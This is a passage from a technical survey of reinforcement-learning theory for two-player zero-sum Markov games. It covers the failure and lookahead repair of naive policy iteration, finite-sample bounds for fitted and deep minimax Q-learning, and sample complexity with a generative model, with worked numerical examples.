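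Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method in 1969 that needs less computation and is now often called naive policy iteration. It takes both players' equilibrium policies from the matrix games and computes the value of that pair. Because both policies are fixed during the evaluation, this only requires solving a system of linear equations. The method is fast when it works, but Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, gave an example in which it cycles forever.

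A game with one state and discount factor $\gamma = 0.75$ is enough to show how this happens. If the maximiser chooses its second action, it pays the minimiser 1 and play continues, whatever the minimiser does. If the maximiser chooses its first action, the minimiser can either pay the maximiser 1 and continue, or end the game with no payment. At the equilibrium, the maximiser chooses its first action, the minimiser ends the game, and the value is 0.

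Suppose naive policy iteration starts from the estimate 4. The matrix then has the rows $(1 + 3,\, 0) = (4, 0)$ and $(-1 + 3,\, -1 + 3) = (2, 2)$. Continuing appears to be worth 3, so the maximiser chooses its second action and pays 1 to keep the game going. The method evaluates this policy as if it would last forever, and paying 1 at every step is worth $-4$. With the estimate $-4$, the rows are $(-2, 0)$ and $(-4, -4)$. The maximiser switches to its first action, and the minimiser pays 1 to keep the game going. Receiving 1 at every step is worth 4, so the estimate returns to 4 and the cycle repeats. Value iteration from the same starting point gives 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, and the method of Hoffman and Karp reaches 0 after two evaluations.

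Such a cycle is impossible for a single agent. The new policy maximises a one-step lookahead in which the old policy was also available, so the value cannot fall at that step, and repeating the argument shows that it never falls. In a game, the maximiser's change raises the value while the minimiser's lowers it. Neither effect has to be larger at every state, and there is no quantity that keeps improving.

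One can also view naive policy iteration as Newton's method for finding a value function with zero Bellman residual, and the jump from 4 to $-4$ as a step that overshoots. In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski proposed shortening the steps by a standard rule and published a proof that the resulting algorithm converges. Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) studied policy iteration from this Newton point of view in *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*. Winnicki and Srikant credit Pérolat's work of that year with finding the gap in Filar and Tolwinski's proof, which relies on the squared residual being smooth, though in general it isn't. More than 30 years after the proof was published, Badger and colleagues confirmed that the algorithm can fail, using small games in which it loops or stops at an arbitrarily bad policy.

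### Lookahead as a repair

Winnicki and Srikant fix the naive method by backing up the estimate several times before extracting the policies. From $V_k$ they compute $\tilde V = T^{L-1}V_k$, take both players' equilibrium policies for $\tilde V$, then apply the backup for that fixed pair $m$ times to get $V_{k+1}$. $L$ is the lookahead depth, and setting $L = 1$ gives the naive method.

In the one-state game, a depth of 2 doesn't break the cycle, because one backup reduces the value estimate from 4 to 2 and the maximiser still gives up immediate reward to continue. With a depth of 3, two backups reduce the estimate from 4 to 0.5. The maximiser then no longer gives up immediate reward to continue, the minimiser ends the game, and the evaluation gives the correct value of 0.

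The general proof replaces monotone improvement by contraction. The lookahead reduces the distance to $V^*$ by a factor of $\gamma^{L-1}$. Evaluating the resulting pair can throw the estimate back, but by no more than a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $L$ is large enough, the combined step still shrinks the error. Their sufficient condition is

$$\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{2\,(1+\gamma^m)\,\gamma^{L-1}}{1-\gamma} < 1,$$

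and under it the method converges exponentially fast in every discounted zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions.

Even with a very large $m$, the condition requires a lookahead depth of 9 for $\gamma = 0.75$, 30 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and 529 for $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the 528 backups inside each lookahead would by themselves cut the error to half a percent of its starting value, but the theorem guarantees only that a full iteration cuts it to about 99 percent. The theorem therefore proves that the repaired method converges, but any speed advantage over value iteration has to come from games that are easier than the worst case. The one-state example is such a game, since a depth of 3 was enough there and the condition requires 9.

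According to Winnicki and Srikant, Bertsekas's *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021) contains another repair, a convergent variant that needs more storage. Badger and colleagues add an adaptive correction to Filar and Tolwinski's method. They prove that their algorithm, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, converges with the same worst-case complexity as value iteration, and in their tests it ran several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent methods. It requires a known model of the game.

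Winnicki and Srikant also analyse a version with linear function approximation, in which the learner evaluates policies at a subset of states and fits a linear function to the results. The limiting error of the value estimate is at most $\delta_{\text{app}}/(1-\kappa)$. Here $\kappa$, which must be below 1, grows with how strongly the features extrapolate from the chosen states to the others. The term $\delta_{\text{app}}$ is the largest error, over all states and all policies encountered, in fitting a policy's true values from that subset. The theorem assumes exact returns at the chosen states, and it measures the fit by its error at the worst state, which least squares on samples does not control.

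## Finite-sample proofs: how many samples fitted value iteration needs

Error-propagation bounds take the size of the regression errors as given. A finite-sample proof bounds the error of a regression on $n$ noisy targets and substitutes the result into an error-propagation bound. Munos and Szepesvári did this for a single agent in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (2008), and the proofs for zero-sum Markov games follow the same plan.

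### The single-agent proof

Munos and Szepesvári assume a generative sampler, a bounded state space, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. Their learner estimates state values. In each round it draws $n$ states from $\sigma$ and calls the sampler $M$ times for each action at each state. Each call returns a reward and a next state, and the learner adds the reward to the discounted value estimate at that next state. It averages the $M$ sums for each action, takes the largest average as the state's target, and fits a function from $\mathcal{F}$ to the $n$ targets.

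Fitted value iteration needs many calls per action because the largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each call returns 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. With $M = 1$ call per action, the target is 1 unless both calls return $-1$, so it averages 0.5. With $M = 100$, it still averages about 0.06. Because of this bias, the error bound of Munos and Szepesvári falls slightly more slowly with the number of samples than the best bounds for ordinary regression.

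Fitted Q-iteration avoids this bias with only one next state per sample, because it leaves all the averaging over next states to the regression.

Munos and Szepesvári analyse two sampling schemes. The multi-sample variant draws new samples in every round, while the single-sample variant draws one set and uses it in all $K$ rounds. They found that reuse does no serious harm, and that with a discount close to 1 it can be expected to give smaller errors from fewer samples. This is probably because such a discount requires many rounds, and fresh sampling divides the available samples among them. But reuse makes the proof harder. From the second round on, the current estimate depends on the noise in the samples, so the proof has to cover every estimate in the class at once instead of a single fixed one.

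For either variant the guarantee has the following form. Given any $\varepsilon > 0$, enough samples and rounds ensure with high probability that

$$\|V^* - V^{\mu_K}\|_{2,\rho} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{C}\; d(T\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}) + \varepsilon, \qquad d(T\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \|f - Tg\|_{2,\sigma},$$

where $C$ is the concentrability coefficient. More samples reduce only $\varepsilon$. The other term stays however much data the learner collects, and it contains what Munos and Szepesvári call the inherent Bellman error: the largest distance from the backup of any function in the class to the nearest function in the class.

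### Realizability and completeness

A function class is realizable if it contains the learner's target, $Q^*$ or $V^*$. It is Bellman complete if it contains the backup of each of its members, which makes the inherent Bellman error zero. Realizability alone does not guarantee that fitted value iteration succeeds, even though the learner only wants $Q^*$ in the end.

Realizability, the assumption that $Q^*$ lies in the class, does not control the error in the regression step. In round $k$ the targets scatter around $TQ_k$, so with unlimited data least squares finds the member of the class closest to $TQ_k$ under $\sigma$. If $TQ_k$ lies outside the class, an error remains, and realizability does not bound it because $TQ_k$ can be far from $Q^*$. Since $Q_k$ depends on the noise and can't be known in advance, the proof takes the worst case of this error over all $Q$ in the class.

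The error can do more than remain. Munos and Szepesvári recall examples from the 1990s, by Baird and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which the class contains the optimal values and every backup is exact, but the estimates diverge. Two states are enough for this. From $x$ play always moves to $y$, at $y$ it stays for ever, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. Let the class consist of the functions with $V(x) = w$ and $V(y) = 2w$. It is realizable, with $w = 0$. The backup of such a function is $2\gamma w$ at both states. If $\sigma$ gives both states equal weight, the next fit minimises

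$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2,$$

which gives $w' = 1.2\,\gamma w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ every round multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and in 100 rounds an initial error of 0.01 grows to 22. The backup shrinks the largest value by a factor of 0.9, but the fit then stretches it by more. With $\gamma$ below $5/6$ the same loop converges.

In this example, the root-mean-square distance from the backup to the class is about $0.57\,|w|$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Because $w$ can be any number, the inherent Bellman error is infinite, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee.

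Enlarging the function class helps with realizability but can break completeness. For example, a class that contains only $V^*$ is complete because $TV^* = V^*$, but adding a function $f$ whose backup $Tf$ is neither $f$ nor $V^*$ makes it incomplete. The impossibility proofs address whether a better algorithm could do without completeness.

### Minimax-FQI: the theorem for games and neural networks

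*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to neural networks and to two players. It starts from the deep Q-network, which Mnih and co-authors applied to Atari games in 2015. That algorithm stores its experience in a large memory, trains on random draws from it, and computes the targets with a second copy of the network, which it updates only periodically. In the two-player version, Minimax-DQN, each target comes from solving a matrix game.

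To prove the theorem, Fan and colleagues replace the memory with independent draws from $\sigma$, and the training between two updates of the second network with an exact least-squares fit. They call the resulting algorithm Minimax-FQI, and it is the fitted Q-iteration of the previous sections. In each of the $K$ rounds, the learner draws $n$ samples that are independent of one another and of all earlier rounds. The function class consists of ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. Each joint action has its own network, with most weights equal to zero.

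Under assumptions on smoothness and coverage, they prove that

$$\|Q^* - Q^{\mu_K,\dagger}\|_{1,\rho} \;\le\; c\,\frac{\gamma\,\phi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; A B\, (\log n)^{c'}\, n^{(\alpha-1)/2} \;+\; \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $Q^{\mu_K,\dagger}$ is the version of $V^{\mu_K,\dagger}$ defined on states and joint actions. The norm is the average absolute difference under $\rho$, which in this theorem is a distribution over states and joint actions. $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards. Like the bound of Perolat and colleagues, this one covers only the maximiser's loss, and the minimiser's follows by symmetry.

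The term with $\gamma^{K+1}$ is the optimisation error, which would remain even if every regression were perfect. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, it equals $400 \times 0.9^{K+1}$ and first falls below 0.1 at $K = 78$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same accuracy takes 1,283 rounds. Adding rounds is easier than making the regressions more accurate, because the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The other terms in the bound are statistical error.

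#### Coverage

The factor $\phi$ is a concentrability coefficient. It uses the root-mean-square ratio between the probabilities under play and under $\sigma$, whereas Perolat and colleagues used the largest ratio. Because $\phi$ enters the bound without a square root, it can still reach the same factor of 1,000 in the earlier example of a deterministic game with a million states.

Fan and colleagues work with continuous states and require $\sigma$ to have a density, which rules out some ordinary games. Suppose the players in a football game return to the same kick-off position after every goal. Play reaches this position with positive probability, but a distribution with a density gives any single point probability zero, so the coefficient is infinite. Randomizing the kick-off position over a small area would remove this particular problem.

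#### Smoothness in place of completeness

Fan and colleagues assume that the backup of every network in the class is a smooth function of the state, or a composition of smooth functions. To see when this holds, write the backup as

$$(Tf)(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \int \mathrm{val} f(s',\cdot,\cdot)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, ds'.$$

The current state $s$ enters the backup only through the reward and the density of the next state. If both are smooth in $s$, the backup is smooth even if $f$ is not. Sufficiently large ReLU networks approximate smooth functions well, so the class of such networks nearly contains its own backups. In such games, one can check this smoothness instead of checking completeness for each function class. Deterministic games can also satisfy the assumption if the reward and the next state depend smoothly on the current state.

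The degree of smoothness determines the exponent $\alpha$. If the reward and the transition density have smoothness $\beta$ (for $\beta = 2$, roughly, bounded first and second derivatives) and the state has $r$ coordinates, then the statistical error falls as

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta + r)}.$$

With smoothness 2 in 4 dimensions this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times the data. In 20 dimensions it is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the error takes 4,096 times the data. (As printed, the theorem sets the last smoothness parameter to 1, which would give $n^{-1/6}$ in 4 dimensions. The proof and the worked example use $\beta$ itself.)

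Special structure can remove much of the dependence on the dimension. If the backup is a sum of functions that each depend on a single coordinate, the rate is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ in any dimension. When the smoothness $\beta$ is 2, halving the error takes less than six times as much data. Games in which the players' positions interact, such as pursuit games, do not have this additive form, but they may have a milder structure that improves the theorem's rate, such as a reward that depends only on the distance between the players.

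#### Approximation bias and variance

The rate comes from a balance between two errors in a single regression. Fan and colleagues prove, up to constants, that

$$\|Q_{k+1} - TQ_k\|_{2,\sigma}^2 \;\le\; 4\, d(T\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F})^2 + c''\,\frac{V_{\max}^2}{n}\,\log N, \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The inherent Bellman error is the bias, and the other term is the variance. $N$ is the covering number of the class, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within $1/n$ of one of them. For a network, $\log N$ is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero weights. A network with more weights can represent more backups but can also fit more of the noise.

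With smoothness 2 in 4 dimensions, a network with $S$ nonzero weights has a bias of about $S^{-1/2}$ and a variance error of about $\sqrt{S/n}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 samples, the best size is $S = 100$, where both errors are 0.1. With 160,000 samples, the best size is 400, where both are 0.05. Keeping 100 weights would reduce the variance error to 0.025 but leave the bias at 0.1. This is why the theorem requires the network to grow with the data, at a rate that depends on the smoothness of the game.

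Networks trained in practice often have more weights than there are samples, which makes this variance term too large to be informative. Fan and colleagues defend sparse networks by citing evidence that large trained networks contain small ones that perform equally well. But least squares over a large class would not necessarily find such a small network. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the squared error, which is difficult for neural networks.

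#### The number of actions, and the constants

The factor $AB$ arises because each joint action has its own network, so the learner has $AB$ functions to fit. If each player has five actions, the factor is 25, and offsetting it at the rate $n^{-1/4}$ takes $25^4$, or about 390,000, times as much data. The proof seems to support a smaller factor. The variance term bounds the squared error and is proportional to $AB$, so taking the square root should leave a factor of $\sqrt{AB} = 5$, which takes $5^4 = 625$ times as much data to offset.

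Fan and colleagues are right that the exponent of $n$ in the statistical error can't be improved, because it matches the best possible rate for estimating functions of the given smoothness from noisy samples. They claim this for the whole statistical error, but the optimality result concerns ordinary regression and does not show that the error in learning games must include the factors $AB$, $\phi$ or $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

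The theorem also doesn't give an actual number of samples, because it leaves the constant $c$ unspecified. This constant includes $V_{\max}$, which is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If coverage stays the same, going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $0.99$ therefore multiplies the statistical error in the bound by about 1,000, although the factor visible in the formula grows only a hundredfold. The range of values also grows tenfold, so the bound gets about 100 times worse relative to that range.

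Because each round draws fresh samples, the learner uses $Kn$ samples in total. A learner with a fixed set of independent samples can split it into $K$ batches, but then each regression uses only one batch. With 78 batches and the rate $n^{-1/4}$, the statistical error is about three times as large as it would be if every round could use the whole set at the same rate.

### Two teams that share no controller

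*Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound for a game between two teams. Every player sees the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. Each team wants to maximise its members' average reward, and all the players' rewards add up to zero. Teammates can exchange messages with their neighbours in a network whose links may change over time. With one player in each team, this is an ordinary two-player game.

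Every player computes targets from its own reward and its own current estimate. To fit one function to all their targets, the members of a team repeatedly adjust their parameters and average them with their neighbours'. After finitely many messages their estimates still differ slightly, and each player uses its own version in the next round. At the end, the team plays the average of its members' policies.

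For the maximising team, the bound has the form

$$\|Q^* - Q^{\mu_K,\dagger}\|_{2,\rho} \le G\,\big(d + e_n + \sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\bar\epsilon\,\big) + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\epsilon_K + \frac{4\sqrt{2}\,V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\gamma^{K/2}, \qquad G = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and holds with high probability. The inherent Bellman error $d$ and the estimation error $e_n$ play the same roles as before. The terms with $\bar\epsilon$ and $\bar\epsilon_K$ are new. They measure how far the members' estimates are from the exact joint fit, in the worst earlier round and in the last round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deviation of 0.001 in every round can add about $0.32\sqrt{C} + 0.025$ to the loss, so small disagreements matter when coverage is poor.

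If the estimates are linear in features that can be distinguished in the data, and the network is connected often enough, the disagreement shrinks geometrically with the number of messages. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues give no such rate and instead assume a bound on the disagreement at every state and joint action. The optimisation term is also looser than in Minimax-FQI. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, it takes 208 rounds instead of 78 to fall below 0.1.

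In the bound of Zhang and colleagues, the estimation error for a fixed class falls as $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 16 times the data. The one-round bound of Fan and colleagues gives $n^{-1/2}$ for a class of fixed size, so halving the error takes only four times the data. The size of the opposing team has no direct effect on Zhang and colleagues' bound. The number of joint actions enters the estimation error only through its logarithm, because they measure the capacity of one class shared by all joint actions. With five players a side and four moves each, there are about a million joint actions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 14.

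Large teams are still difficult. If all the players in the data choose their moves at random, each joint action appears about once in a million samples from a given state, which alone can contribute a factor of 1,000 to $\sqrt{C}$. The learner also has to solve matrix games with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

### Learning from one long trajectory

Zhang and colleagues allow dependent samples. Their data come from a single trajectory, recorded while both teams follow a fixed policy, and the learner reuses it in every round. The approach goes back to single-agent work. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) proved finite-time bounds for learning from a "sufficiently rich trajectory" generated by another policy. Its companion, *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári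 and Munos, 2008), analyzes policy iteration from a single trajectory of a fixed policy.

Successive states of a trajectory resemble each other, so a million steps contain less information than a million independent samples. The proofs handle this by assuming that the process mixes, meaning that two states depend less on each other the further apart they are in time. If states 50 steps apart are nearly independent, a million steps contain at least about as much information as 20,000 independent samples.

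The two-team theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the behaviour policy is stochastic and fixed. It also assumes that the sequence of states and joint actions is stationary, so that every step has the same distribution $\sigma$, and mixes exponentially fast. The concentrability coefficient for $\sigma$ must be finite. The learner does not need to know the mixing rate or the policy that the other players followed.

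A process can mix fast and still have poor coverage. In the corridor of 20 rooms described earlier, a player who picks doors at random returns to the start every other step on average. Each return erases the effect of earlier steps, so the process mixes very fast. But it spends only about one step in a million in the last room, which a player who always takes the right door is certain to reach. The concentrability coefficient is finite, as the theorem requires, but can be so large that the bound is useless for any realistic amount of data.

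#### Neural minimax Q-learning

*An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024) analyses a version of Littman's minimax-Q that uses a neural network of any depth with a smooth activation function. After every transition, the learner adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference between estimate and target, and keeps them within a fixed distance of their random initial values. Within that distance, a wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

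Ke and colleagues bound the mean squared distance between the learner's estimate, linearised in this way, and a projected fixed point. A projected fixed point is a function in the linearised class that stays the same when it is backed up and then replaced by the nearest function in the class. After $t$ steps the squared distance is of order $1/t$, apart from logarithms and a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. They describe this as a sample complexity of order $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a squared error, so halving the error itself takes about four times the data if the network is wide enough.

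The bound limits how far the learner's estimate is from the projected fixed point, measured under the behaviour policy's distribution. It does not cover the duality gap, and the projected fixed point may differ from $Q^*$. In games with simultaneous moves, the targets can also be wrong because they take a maximum and a minimum over single actions rather than mixtures. For the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ from the introduction, this gives 1, but the equilibrium value is 1.5. The rule is correct for states where only one player moves, or where the minimiser sees the maximiser's action before replying.

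The behaviour policy has to be fixed, and from any starting state the distribution of states must approach its long-run form at a geometric rate. Ke and colleagues add two conditions on the gradient of the network at its initial weights, a vector $g(s,a,b)$ that describes how each weight affects the estimate. The smallest nonzero singular value of the matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}(g g^\top)$, averaged over the behaviour policy's states and actions, must stay above some positive constant once the network is wide enough. And for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

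$$(1-\kappa)^2\, \Sigma \;\succeq\; \gamma^2\, \Sigma^*,$$

where $\Sigma^*$ is the same average with the behaviour policy's actions replaced by the actions that the max-min rule could select for any two settings of the weights. The symbol $\succeq$ means that, for every possible change of the weights, the left side gives at least as large a mean squared change in the estimates as the right side.

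This comparison of $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma^*$ is much stronger than it looks. Suppose there are finitely many states and the weights can change the estimate for one state and joint action without changing the others, as in a table. Some setting of the weights makes any given joint action the max-min choice. Applied to a change in that one estimate, the condition requires the behaviour policy to choose this joint action in this state with probability at least $\gamma^2/(1-\kappa)^2$, which is more than $\gamma^2$. The same holds for all $AB$ joint actions, and their probabilities add up to 1, so

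$$\gamma < \frac{1}{\sqrt{AB}}.$$

If each player has two actions, $\gamma$ must be below 0.5, and if each has five, it must be below 0.2. No behaviour policy allows a larger $\gamma$, because choosing uniformly at random already makes the smallest action probability as large as possible. If $1-\gamma$ is the probability of stopping at each step, a game with $\gamma = 0.5$ lasts two steps on average.

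Networks that treat different joint actions alike can satisfy the condition at larger discounts. But Ke and colleagues support their condition on singular values with results about very wide networks on finite problems. In those results, the gradients at different inputs are linearly independent, so the network can change each estimate separately and the calculation for the table applies to it too.

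#### Over-relaxed minimax Q-learning

Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Game*, tried to speed up minimax Q-learning by successive over-relaxation, an old technique for solving equations iteratively. With a parameter $u \ge 1$, the target becomes

$$u\,\big(r + \gamma\, \mathrm{val}\, Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big) + (1-u)\, \mathrm{val}\, Q(s,\cdot,\cdot).$$

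Over-relaxation by a factor $u > 1$ leaves the equilibrium values of the states unchanged but can make errors shrink faster. If every joint action leaves the state unchanged with probability at least $(u-1)/(u\gamma)$, the contraction factor falls from $\gamma$ to $1 - u(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $u = 1.5$, the required probability is about 37 percent and the contraction factor falls to 0.85. If some joint action always changes the state, this argument does not justify any over-relaxation.

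The algorithm uses deep networks, but the convergence theorem covers only estimates of the form $Q(s,a,b) = \psi(s,a,b)^\top \theta$ with known features $\psi$. For these estimates, the distance between the weights and their limit $\theta^*$ falls as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ steps, so reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. As with neural minimax Q-learning, the guarantee applies to the estimate, not the duality gap.

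The behaviour policy is explicitly required to visit each component often enough that, for some number of steps $\tau$ and some $p > 0$, each component has probability at least $p$ of being visited at any given time, whatever happened up to $\tau$ steps earlier. Gautam and colleagues adapted this condition from Qu and Wierman's analysis of asynchronous updates. In a table, where a component is one state and joint action, the condition ensures that the behaviour policy keeps trying every joint action in every state. With linear features, a single sample can update all the weights, so a behaviour policy can satisfy the condition without ever trying most joint actions.

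Most of the proof depends on two other assumptions. First, the noise in each update must have mean zero given everything that came before. Independent samples satisfy this, but a trajectory generally doesn't, because the current state already determines part of the next update. Second, the expected update, a function $F(\theta)$, must be a contraction.

The proof also analyses a recursion that differs from the algorithm's update. The update subtracts $\psi\psi^\top\theta$ from the weights, whereas the recursion subtracts $\theta$. With more than one feature, these vectors generally differ because $\psi\psi^\top$ has rank one. They agree on average if the features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, but even then their difference adds noise that the proof leaves out.

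Gautam and colleagues state that the contraction assumption holds in their setting. The two-state example, which has a single feature and $u = 1$, is a counterexample. Rescaling the feature to mean square 1 gives $F(\theta) = 1.2\,\gamma\,\theta$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ each application of $F$ increases the error by 8 percent.

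## Proofs that assume a generative sampler

A learner with a generative sampler chooses the sampling distribution $\sigma$ itself, whereas proofs for a single trajectory must assume that the behaviour policy visits the whole state-action space often enough.

### A game with ten stages

Suppose a deterministic game begins with ten stages in which only the maximiser acts. At each stage, one of the maximiser's four actions leads onward and the other three end the game with payoff 0. In the last state, both players pick heads or tails, and the maximiser receives 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Both should choose each with probability 1/2, so the last state is worth 1/2. The maximiser can reach it with certainty, so the whole game is also worth 1/2.

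If the data come from a maximiser who picks actions at random, only one episode in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ reaches the last state on average. A policy that always picks the correct action reaches it in every episode, so a concentrability coefficient defined by the largest ratio of these probabilities is at least 1,048,576. A dataset of 100,000 episodes has a 91 percent chance of not containing the last state. In that case, fitted Q-iteration assigns every state a value of 0, and its regressions fit the data perfectly.

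A learner that remembers which actions failed does much better. It fails in at most three episodes at each stage, so it reaches the matching game by the 31st episode. It sees the game's other outcomes in three more visits, for a total of at most 209 steps.

With a sampler, the learner can query the last state directly. The game has $10 \times 4 + 2 \times 2 = 44$ combinations of state and joint action, and querying each one once reveals all the rules. If the learner draws its regression samples uniformly from these 44, no policy can visit any combination with more than 44 times its probability under $\sigma$.

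The sampler helps this much only because the game has few states. Suppose that wrong choices led to further positions instead of ending the game, making it a tree with $4^{10}$ final positions, and that only one of these, chosen at random, contained the matching game. The learner could go straight to any final position but would need about 524,000 queries on average to find the right one. Some lower bounds hold even with a sampler because it gives the learner access to every state but does not identify which states matter. The positive results either let the number of samples grow with the number of states or assume that the states share a known structure.

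### Games whose states can be listed

When transitions are random, the learner has to repeat each query. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, settled how often for turn-based games. With $S$ states, $A$ actions in each and rewards between 0 and 1, their variant of Q-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium from a total of about

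$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Azar and co-authors had proved a lower bound of the same form for a single agent, which is a special case, so only the logarithmic factors leave room for improvement. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives 100,000 samples per state and action at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 100 million at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The third power comes from bounding the variance over a whole play rather than at each step separately. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of the next state can vary by up to 10. If it varied that much at each of ten steps, an average over $N$ samples would be off by about $10/\sqrt N$ per step, or $100/\sqrt N$ in total. But the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most about 100. Spread evenly over ten steps, that gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 per step and a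 total error of about $32/\sqrt N$. An accuracy of 0.1 then requires about 100,000 samples instead of a million.

Cui and Yang (2020), in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game*, reached the same rate without a special learning rule. The learner samples every state and action equally often, takes the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting game with any planning algorithm. The proof is difficult because the computed policy depends on the same samples used to estimate its value. Cui and Yang perturb the rewards slightly, so that with high probability the best action in each state is better than the rest by a clear margin. The planner can then return only finitely many policies, and the proof can cover each one. Their theorem also covers coarse accuracies, up to the full range of values, whereas Sidford and colleagues require $\varepsilon$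 below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an accuracy of 10 on a range of 100 takes about 10,000 samples per state and action.

If both players move at once, the same method has to estimate transitions for every joint action. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games...* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves that about $SAB/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough to estimate the equilibrium value. With an arbitrary planner, its guarantee for the policies has a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ instead, which means a hundred times as many samples at $\gamma = 0.9$. To recover the factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, Zhang and colleagues add a small penalty to each matrix game, for example one based on entropy, so that the equilibrium strategies change gradually with the matrix entries. Cui and Yang's description of this planning step as computationally intractable seems too strong, because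 value iteration finds the values of the estimated game, and the penalised matrix game in each state is then a standard problem with a unique solution.

#### When the cost grows with A times B

Zhang, Kakade and colleagues proved that the factor $AB$ is unavoidable for a learner that sees the rewards only after sampling, because rewards chosen afterwards can make any joint action decisive. Their lower bound for a learner that knows the rewards while sampling contains $A + B$ instead. The two bounds have the same order when one player has a single action, which is why the distinction had not come up in single-agent work.

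*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for finite-horizon games in which the number of samples scales with $A+B$ rather than $AB$. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and runs many rounds of sampling at each step. In each round, it samples each of the maximiser's $A$ actions once in every state, paired with an action drawn from the minimiser's current policy. It does the same for the minimiser's $B$ actions, with the roles reversed. Each player then updates its policy to favour actions that have done well, with probabilities exponential in the actions' estimated values. The algorithm returns a weighted average of each player's policies over the rounds.

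A player in this scheme never needs the individual entries of the matrix. It needs to know how well each of its own actions does against the opponent's current mixture, and it can estimate that average directly. With 100 actions per player, a round takes 200 queries per state, whereas sampling every joint action once takes 10,000. The total is about

$$\frac{H^4 S (A+B)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and it matches a lower bound with $\max(A,B)$ in place of $A+B$, up to logarithms and a factor of two. The power of $H$ is four because the transitions may differ from step to step, which gives the learner $H$ separate tables to estimate.

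For a single agent, or when players take turns, sampling every state and action equally often is optimal. With simultaneous moves, an optimal learner has to adapt its queries to what it has seen, and it must sample again if the rewards change. The plug-in method of Zhang and colleagues can reuse its samples, and handling $M$ reward functions multiplies the number it needs by only about $\log M$. With five actions per player, the plug-in method's sample size scales with $AB = 25$ and the adaptive method's with $A+B = 10$, so someone who expects to revise the rewards more than once or twice may need fewer samples in total with the plug-in method.

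### Turn-based games with known features

All of these counts are proportional to $S$. A turn-based version of the pursuit game on a 100 by 100 grid has 100 million joint positions and five moves at each, so 100,000 samples per state and action add up to 50 trillion samples.

Jia, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Feature-Based Q-Learning for Two-Player Stochastic Games*, removed the dependence on $S$ for turn-based games in which the transitions have the form

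$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \phi_k(s,a)\,\psi_k(s').$$

The learner knows the $d$ features $\phi_k$ and the rewards, but not the functions $\psi_k$. For example, a board game might have $d$ decks of cards, with the next position drawn from one of them. The current position and the move determine the probability $\phi_k(s,a)$ of drawing from deck $k$, and $\psi_k$ describes the cards in that deck. Even if the game has millions of positions, the learner has to learn about only $d$ decks.

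With such transitions, the expected value of the next state is linear in the features for every estimate $V$:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \sum_{k=1}^d \phi_k(s,a)\,w_k, \qquad w_k = \sum_{s'} \psi_k(s')\,V(s').$$

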